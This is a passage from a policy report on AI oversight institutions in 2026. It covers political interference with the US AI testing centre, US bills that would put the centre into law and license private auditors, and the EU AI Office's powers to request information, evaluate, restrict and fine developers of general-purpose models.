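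The centre was well placed to run that comparison because it had agreements with all the main American developers. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, and that Fall was briefed on the model's technical abilities. The centre does not appear to have published a comparison, and Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

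The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes a struggle among people with access to the president. They included the chief of staff, Susie Wiles; the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent; and David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser. Politico named seven officials who took part in the discussions, none of them from NIST. Four worked in the White House, two led Commerce or its export control bureau, and one was Bessent. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access.

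Personal relations seem to have mattered too. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an unnamed White House official said "our hands were tied" and complained about how Anthropic communicated. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Wiles did not usually handle AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's worry that Mythos could threaten the financial sector.

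Elected leaders and their advisers are entitled to consider more than test results, especially when they think an attack may be close. A testing centre without regulatory powers should not expect to make the decision. The problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether the centre's evidence supported the restriction, contradicted it or came too late to affect it.

Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government approved. The administration later let GPT-5.6 go ahead, and Transformer again describes the centre as having only a marginal role in the decision. Formally, the order had left companies free to release models without permission. Ropes & Gray had warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow a voluntary system, but OpenAI was responding to a direct request before the framework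 existed.

Transformer points to another sign that the American centre is weak. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that the American centre found. This is some evidence of weakness but not proof, because the companies choose what to include and the centre may report sensitive findings privately.

### Khanna's questions

On 13 August Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about these events. Khanna (2026) asked why the White House had removed Burns and Fall, why the centre had taken down documents about its agreements and why officials had blocked its assessments. He also asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda, and requested a reply by 1 September.

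His account of Burns follows the Post's reporting. His claim that the White House also ousted Fall is less well supported, since the department said Fall resigned and Reuters found no stated reason. His concern about China is easier to document. The AI Action Plan had asked for this work, so the administration seemed to be neglecting its own plan.

Khanna belonged to the House minority, which could ask questions but generally could not compel answers. Democrats will have more power to investigate when they take control of Congress in January 2027.

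### A new name, an accord and a task force

In September Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". On 29 September the White House unveiled an executive order that used the term, along with a voluntary accord between the government and AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented cooperation with the companies as preferable to regulation. On 30 September NIST revised its general page on AI, first published in 2017 and now titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

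The new name did not obviously change the centre's purpose. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main point of contact, but now refers to "SI systems".

The accord matters more for who does the testing, because companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems behave as intended. They also agreed to try to prevent their systems from accessing other people's systems in unintended ways. Officials met six of the companies on 3 December: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies would also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

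External auditors could examine far more systems than a small government centre, and could check a company's internal controls as well as its finished models. But the company hires the auditor and can limit the auditor's access. AP reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked AP what role was left for government testers if companies relied on internal teams and outside evaluators. The centre could check the auditors' methods or repeat some of their tests, but CNA's account of the December milestones includes no such task.

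The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, changes who oversees the policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads this coordinating group. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The group has no leader from the Commerce Department, which the centre is part of.

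The Force does not test models itself. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it started work in mid-October on a 120-day timetable and told AI laboratories to report incidents. At a meeting on 12 November, its vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, described progress on national standards for these reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A defence official presented this work even though technical standards are NIST's speciality and the centre had produced guidance on preparing for incidents.

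### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information, citing an unnamed White House official, reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Nobody published their names. Reuters summarised the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Commerce began to share control in about April, before the executive order and around the time Burns left.

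AP's report of 8 November describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement at different stages, or the plan may have changed. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. An informal arrangement would leave the centre inside NIST with Raman as acting head, but its staff might receive instructions from people outside their official chain of command.

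The White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made. The events of June support this argument. The centre apparently tested an Anthropic model while people elsewhere decided its future, and the results might have been harder to ignore if one of the centre's officials had been present. Others told AP that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's taskforce had benefited in this way from its access to Rishi Sunak in 2023.

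Critics fear that the White House will change or bury findings that embarrass it or the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security, and that this encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

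No public evidence shows that anyone has altered the centre's findings, but the reported halt to publication is a serious reason to worry about muted findings. The halt came four months before the reported move, when the centre was inside Commerce, so returning the three officials to NIST would not solve the problem unless the centre also gained some right to publish. Supporters of the move also need to show that it offers more than better access. Sunak's backing came with £100 million, whereas the centre had no permanent head and a budget of about $10 million a year when AP reported on it.

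Access that depends on particular officials can also disappear quickly. Cairncross was one of the two people meant to supervise the centre's officials, but in November, within about six weeks of the reported plan, the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, cites an unnamed person who said that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Stephen Miller had by then become chief of staff, the post to which the Super Intelligence Force reports.

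## Bills to put the US centre into law

Only Congress can give the US centre a legal basis that a president or commerce secretary cannot withdraw. Three proposals from 2026 would establish the centre by statute but leave its own testing voluntary. Three stronger proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of them has become law.

### Three versions of a statute

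The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which two senators from each party introduced on 26 February, would keep the centre inside NIST, under NIST's director. The centre's mission would be to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Its 17 functions include work suited to a testing institute, such as checking whether existing evaluation methods work, and tasks that have little to do with testing, such as listing priority occupations for AI training. The section on the centre contains no reference to frontier models or to testing before release, so it would give the centre a legal basis without protecting its best-known work.

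Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill that comes closer to what the centre does. His *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have the director set up voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their frontier systems for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, using classified tests where necessary. The centre would also assess models from foreign adversaries and have 180 days to define which systems count as frontier. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the old initials. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

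The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is much broader, also covering schools, workers and cybersecurity. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the draft takes over text from the Senate bill. The draft expands the centre's list of duties to 27. It would also put the centre directly under the commerce secretary instead of in NIST, and have the centre license private auditors for the largest developers.

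| | Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Great American AI Act (House draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Main functions | Voluntary standards, test methods and assessments | Evaluations of American and adversary models; voluntary standards | Similar, plus licensing auditors and receiving incident reports |
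| Head | No separate head; NIST's director is responsible | Commerce secretary appoints, acting through an under secretary | Commerce secretary appoints |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary for the centre, compulsory for licensed auditors |
| Publication | Must publish security guidance; may release aggregated information | Must publish standards; may publish evaluations | Must publish summaries of audit findings; no general duty to publish its own evaluations |
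| Money | None in the section on the centre | Up to $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Up to $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| End date | None in the section on the centre | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

The AI Security and Innovation Act also allows the commerce secretary to study moving the centre from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department. The study is optional because the bill uses the word "may", though press accounts tend to treat it as a requirement.

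### Limits on publishing and using results

All three texts protect the information companies share with the centre, because developers would otherwise have good reason to share less. But these protections have awkward side effects.

Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director may publish any evaluation, but needs a developer's consent to reveal information the developer provided. A company that lent the centre an unreleased model could argue that the test results reveal such information. The centre would not face this problem with a Chinese model that anyone can download. The act could therefore reinforce the pattern of 2026, when the centre published more about Chinese models than about American ones.

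The same act bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. If the centre tested a model under a voluntary agreement and found that it gives real help with a biological weapon, the director could tell the National Security Council. But if the Commerce Department then restricted exports of the model as a result, the developer could sue, arguing that the act forbids this use of the evidence. A court would first have to decide whether a test result counts as information the developer provided, and it might well decide that it does not. If it does count, officials might have to repeat the test on a copy of the model they had obtained some other way.

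The Great American AI Act draft contains a similar bar, which seems to conflict with its audit rules. The centre is supposed to refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement, but the bar appears to cover information that companies supply under those rules. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily fix.

The Senate bill goes furthest in protecting company information. Only the company and the centre could see content the company had marked confidential, and other agencies would receive aggregated information with identifying details removed. That might reassure developers, but it would make it hard for the centre to warn the NSA about a particular model.

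### How the licensing of auditors would work

The audit rules in the Great American AI Act draft cover any company that has begun training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The process has five steps:

1. An organisation that wants a licence sends the centre a plan of its tests and methods. The centre's director must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that the plan is adequate for each type of catastrophic risk.
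2. Within a year of the act's passage, and every six months after that, each large developer hires a licensed auditor.
3. The developer gives the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose narrow security rules, and the auditor must report any significant limit on its access.
4. The auditor tells the centre whether the developer is complying with the act, whether its safeguards are adequate, and what it should correct.
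5. Within 30 days the developer tells the centre what it has done or will do, and attaches the auditor's signed opinion on whether that is enough.

An auditor has seven days to report new information that overturns an earlier finding. The centre can order extra audits, including audits to check another auditor's findings. It must revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor approved turn out to be inadequately safeguarded.

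The draft's standard for "adequate" safeguards is loose. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping with a weapon or escaping control. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A commercially valuable model could therefore pass even if it is fairly dangerous, and two honest auditors could disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk. Transformer adds that the draft would not require companies to follow their auditors' recommendations.

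The draft would also require developers to open their systems to the private auditors they hire, but developers could still refuse to give the centre a model. The centre would see the auditors' reports and could order a second audit, so it would know more than it does today, though mostly through the auditors.

Supporters of this approach think private auditors can adapt faster than the law. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a group that favours independent verification, called for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition may not make auditors accountable, because developers choose and pay them and have some reason to prefer lenient ones. The threat of losing a licence helps, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless auditor could keep its licence for years before anyone noticed.

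The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint that also relied on private assessors. It suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. This is persuasive for now, because building an auditing profession from nothing takes time and the draft would allow very little. Large developers would have up to a year to arrange their first audit, and the section establishing the centre would expire after three years.

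### The centre's money

For 2026 Congress again appropriated up to $10 million for the centre. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. The loan is spread over two years, so Transformer puts the centre's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million. When the loan runs out, the centre's funding will fall back to $10 million unless Congress provides more.

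Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million a year, but his bill would authorise $20 million. According to Transformer, a House rule stops bills from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and the ceiling for the centre was $20 million. At the June meeting, Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, said in an opening statement that the figure should perhaps be even higher. But he did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill", which fits Transformer's account of the rule.

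Even $20 million would only be a ceiling on later appropriations. The last year of authorised money may also be of limited use, because if the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the section would expire five years later, three months into the 2032 financial year.

The Great American AI Act draft would let the centre charge licensed auditors and large developers fees up to the cost of its work, and spend the proceeds without waiting for an appropriation. The centre would first have to set the fees through a formal rule, with public comment. A developer could challenge that rule in court, but could not legally stop paying because it disliked a finding. The fees would therefore protect the centre from an unfriendly appropriations committee without giving any one company much control over it.

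The centre also needs permission to pay competitive salaries. The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow the centre to hire up to 15 experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove that limit but withdrew it too. His earlier draft with Trahan had no such limit and would have removed a similar one from the law governing NIST.

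Funding for the centre has support in both parties. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have backed the $100 million. At a hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" and said the government struggled to recruit testers who could earn more in industry. That summer, Transformer estimated that UK AISI had almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. A $100 million appropriation would have given the centre slightly more funding than the British institute had at the time.

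### Three stronger proposals

By December the debate had moved from protecting a centre for voluntary testing to creating a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would allow the government to block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who would do the testing, and so in how much work they would leave for the centre.

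**The FRONTIER Act** grew out of the Great American AI Act draft. As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), so its drafters split it up and introduced the frontier safety rules separately on 23 July. Most of the requirements no longer depended on a company's revenue. The higher tiers of obligation depend on spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which would cover a company that spends heavily before it earns much.

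Trahan revised the bill in November. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, because it contains no binding federal safety standards and leaves testing to private verification organisations. The centre's most natural role would be to develop the methods these organisations use and to repeat tests whose results look doubtful. It could do this within the new regulator or alongside it, but if it were separate, the regulator would have to be willing to consider its advice.

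**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Schiff argued in October that companies could not police themselves because of "too much profit motive" and competitive pressure, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Private organisations would again run the tests, but an official would have to decide whether the results justified a licence. The centre's staff are obvious candidates to advise on that decision, since few people elsewhere in government have tested as many frontier models.

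A staff shortage would also weaken a licensing system. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the strength of this kind of requirement depends on the centre's capacity to keep up with new releases. With too few experts, officials would either delay models for months or approve them without proper review, and companies would press hard for quick approval.

**The SAFE AI Act** would give the centre the most to do. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Testing before internal use matters because a company may rely on a powerful model for its own research long before releasing it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

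The draft would also let the centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or what goes into building them, and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That would make it a powerful regulator, and developers might volunteer less information. Compulsory testing would recover some of that information, but it would not encourage a company's engineers to point out problems the testers had missed.

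House members Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within months, so developers could release several generations of models before the evaluators were in place.

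### What a statute would have prevented in 2026

Transformer argues that writing the centre into law would help shield it from political influence. The events of 2026 are a good test of this claim, and the table shows which of them each of the three weaker texts would have prevented if it had been in force.

| Event in 2026 | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
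|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns's removal as director | No | No | No |
| Removal of the web page on testing agreements | No | No | No |
| NSA given the main role in classified cyber tests | No | No | No |
| Reported halt to publishing model assessments | No | Possibly | Only for summaries of audits |
| Centre's weak role in decisions on Anthropic's models | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Change of name in the autumn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
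| Plan for three officials to answer to the White House | Not if Commerce agreed | Not if Commerce agreed | Not if Commerce agreed |

The bills would certainly have made a difference only to the centre's name. None of them gives the centre's head a fixed term or limits the reasons for dismissal, so the White House could still have pressed the Commerce Department to drop Burns. Both House texts set a three-month deadline for appointing a director, but this seems to apply only to the first appointment, so the post could still have stayed empty after Chris Fall resigned in July.

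The AI Security and Innovation Act would have helped a little with publication. It lets the director decide whether to publish, so he could have cited the law when White House officials asked for a pause. But he would have been defying people with enough influence to have him removed. A duty to publish within a set time, with a short list of reasons for withholding details, would be much harder to evade. The draft Great American AI Act comes close to this for audits. The centre would have to publish regular summaries and could remove only what was necessary to protect trade secrets, national security or public safety. Congress could apply the same rule to the centre's own tests.

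The most useful protection in the House texts has attracted little attention. Both require the White House to include the centre's director in any formal interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and allow the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. In June, that might have let Fall take part when officials discussed Anthropic's models. However, much of that decision seems to have come from private conversations among senior officials, which a court would be unlikely to consider an interagency process.

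The bills would protect the centre best against abolition, which nobody attempted in 2026. Transformer writes that the centre has been sidelined but is not under threat. Protection against closure would still be useful, because a future commerce secretary may be more hostile. But the Great American AI Act draft would provide it for only three years. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the protection would have expired in the first year of the next presidency.

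The stronger proposals would not necessarily make the centre more independent. The SAFE AI Act would give the power to block a model to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss. In June the administration restricted two models without such a law. A statutory blocking power would give such restrictions a clearer legal route, but it would also make control of the centre more valuable to a White House that wanted to favour one company or punish another.

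### NIST, a separate agency or another department

The main argument for keeping the centre at NIST is continuity. The centre already shares NIST's laboratories and reputation for neutral measurement, and under all three statutory texts it would keep working with NIST's scientists. Staying also avoids a disruptive move while models are improving quickly. The argument is weaker if the centre gains the power to license, fine or block, because NIST has never been a regulator and companies might then become wary of its other laboratories.

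A separate agency could have its own budget and a head who reported directly to the secretary. The Great American AI Act draft would place the centre outside NIST but still inside Commerce. That would remove one layer of management but leave the conflict that Transformer identifies between the department's main purpose, which is to promote economic growth, and safety findings that can hinder it.

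Other proposals would take testing out of the existing departments. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers and is funded by them. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a National AI Charter Authority that would be funded by fees and manage federal testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes this as a framework, not yet a bill, under which Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. An industry-funded body could more easily pay good salaries, but it would need strong rules to stop its funders from controlling it.

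Some members of the House science committee have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The Department of Energy is the strongest candidate because it already handles nuclear secrets and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But that agreement makes it a partner of the companies it would test, so the move would replace one conflict of interest with another. The Defense Department would be a poor choice as a neutral tester because it is a large customer for AI and was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic in 2026. The State Department has expertise in diplomacy, but the centre's main work is technical.

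All of these departments answer to the president, so none would have shielded the centre from the White House, which was behind most of the reported interference in 2026. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish would probably do more for the centre's independence than moving it, and Congress could add both to a bill that left it in NIST. If Congress also decides to give the centre regulatory powers, the case for a separate agency becomes much stronger.

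### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November. From January they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

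Trump would quite likely veto a strong bill. He has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation in favour of voluntary commitments. When the Great American AI Act draft appeared, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes possible openings where the parties agree, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

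State law is another obstacle. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies build AI models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that this provision made it harmful overall. All three of the December proposals let stronger state laws stand. That wins over many Democrats but removes the main thing the technology industry hoped to get in return for federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether companies would accept a federal minimum that still left them with different rules in different states. Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised bill by 4 December.

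Committees are also competing for jurisdiction over the subject. The science committee has handled the centre's statute, while the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to a report cited by Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from them. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus to help write bills. The caucus may ease some of these disputes, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.

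A modest bill for the centre has the best chance of passing. The AI Security and Innovation Act passed its committee with no votes against, and it would create no new regulation and give the centre more money, which Kratsios supports in principle. In September Obernolte still hoped to combine the science committee's bills with the frontier safety rules for a House vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

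## The European Union: a testing body with legal powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already compel access to AI models, a power that American lawmakers are still debating. It exercises this power through its AI Office, which tests models, enforces rules, writes guidance and promotes the use of AI. Within the Office, the AI safety unit, known as A3, most resembles a testing institute.

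### An office older than its law

The Commission created the Office on 24 January 2024, seven weeks after negotiators agreed the main terms of the AI Act and six months before the Act came into force. It wanted to begin preparing for the Act as early as possible. The Commission did not need a vote to create the Office, because the Office is part of its own administration. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the Office belongs to the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, and follows its annual management plan.

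The European Parliament had proposed a central office to apply all the rules on AI, but negotiators reduced it to a part of the Commission with its own budget line, according to hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv. Officials already disagreed about how much autonomy it should have. The January decision did not mention a separate budget line. Under that decision, DG CONNECT was to staff the Office mainly by moving people and money from other work, and to pay its running costs from the AI portion of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund.

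The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, then supplied the legal duties. The result is an unusual mix of the forms a testing institute can take. The power to evaluate models is as secure as a statutory body's, because only the EU's legislators can remove it. But the Commission decides how many evaluators to employ, who leads them and which department they belong to, much as a British minister does with UK AISI.

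### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission's powers cover developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Article 53 requires these developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

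Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The legal duties apply to all of these companies, whether or not they signed.

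An investigation would normally start with a request for documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and for any other information it needs to judge compliance. The article, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, also allows the Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request.

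**Evaluation (Article 92).** The Office can then test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, a committee of the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for testing. The Office may check whether a developer is meeting its obligations if the documents do not settle the question, or it may investigate a systemic risk at EU level. On the second ground, the Office does not have to request documents first, which could save weeks in an emergency. The Commission can demand access through an application programming interface (API), the channel software uses to query a model, or through other technical means, including source code. Its request must include reasons, a deadline and a warning about fines.

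The European Commission specified what access means in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission can ask for a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which keeps the tests secret.

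**Corrective measures (Article 93).** If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on reporting by Politico. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding.

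Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, including one that withholds information or refuses access to its model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could pay up to €15 million, or 30 per cent of its sales. For the largest developers, losing access to the European market is probably a greater threat than a fine.

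The procedure protects companies but takes time. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can see most of the file. A contested case could easily continue after the developer has replaced the model involved.

The July regulation lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases. If there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. A developer might challenge such an order in court. The Commission based the regulation mainly on two articles that let it set out how evaluations and fining procedures work, and the court would have to decide whether they also support a temporary ban.

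### The scientific panel and outside evaluators

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert gives the Office a recognised reason to evaluate the model but does not oblige it to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the Commission can decline. Because the panel cannot start an investigation on its own, it works mainly as an early warning system, though an ignored alert could embarrass the Commission if it became public.

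By the start of August 2026 the panel had only just held its first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. His work covers innovation and adoption as well as model testing.

Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. It can recruit them in three ways:

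- It can publish a call for applicants and keep a standing list of those it accepts, from which it can choose without a further competition.
- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- It can buy the work through the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources when it judges an expert's independence, along with any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests. The developer can object, but the Commission can remove the expert because of the objection only if it clearly proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. This largely prevents developers from vetoing evaluators they dislike.

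The 12-month rule will be awkward to apply. Few organisations outside government have much experience of testing frontier models, and several, such as METR, gained it by working with developers. The Commission only has to take an evaluator's contracts with developers into account, so it could still hire one that has worked for them. If it applied the rule strictly, it might be left with independent experts who had never worked with an unreleased frontier model.

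### The powers in use

The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, as the Act had scheduled, even though the EU was postponing other parts of the Act. The "digital omnibus", an amending package numbered Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules on high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the package also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

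Under the package, when a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Office now oversees the product as well as the model. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* calls this responsibility exclusive, so national authorities no longer share it. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* describes a draft from the negotiations in which member states limited the Office's powers overall but gave its inspectors wide access to companies' premises, documents, employees and data.

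The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents AI developers in dealings with the Office. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but a developer can still be fined for ignoring one.

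Accounts also differ on who received which questions. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to an unstated number of developers and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the figure of more than 30 to safety and security measures. If Mondaq is right, most of the early enforcement concerned copyright and transparency, not dangerous capabilities. The Commission has not named the companies, though some are Chinese.

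| Power | Article | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents or information | 91 | First requests in late August; replies under review in October |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | None announced, and no results published |
| Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None announced |
| Fine a developer | 101 | None announced |

The Office may have run evaluations without announcing them. Article 92 does not require it to publish the results, and the Act protects companies' confidential information. The EU's law is therefore no stronger on publication than UK AISI's founding document. UK AISI has published far more than the Office about what frontier models can do, although it has no power to demand access to them.

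### Access by negotiation

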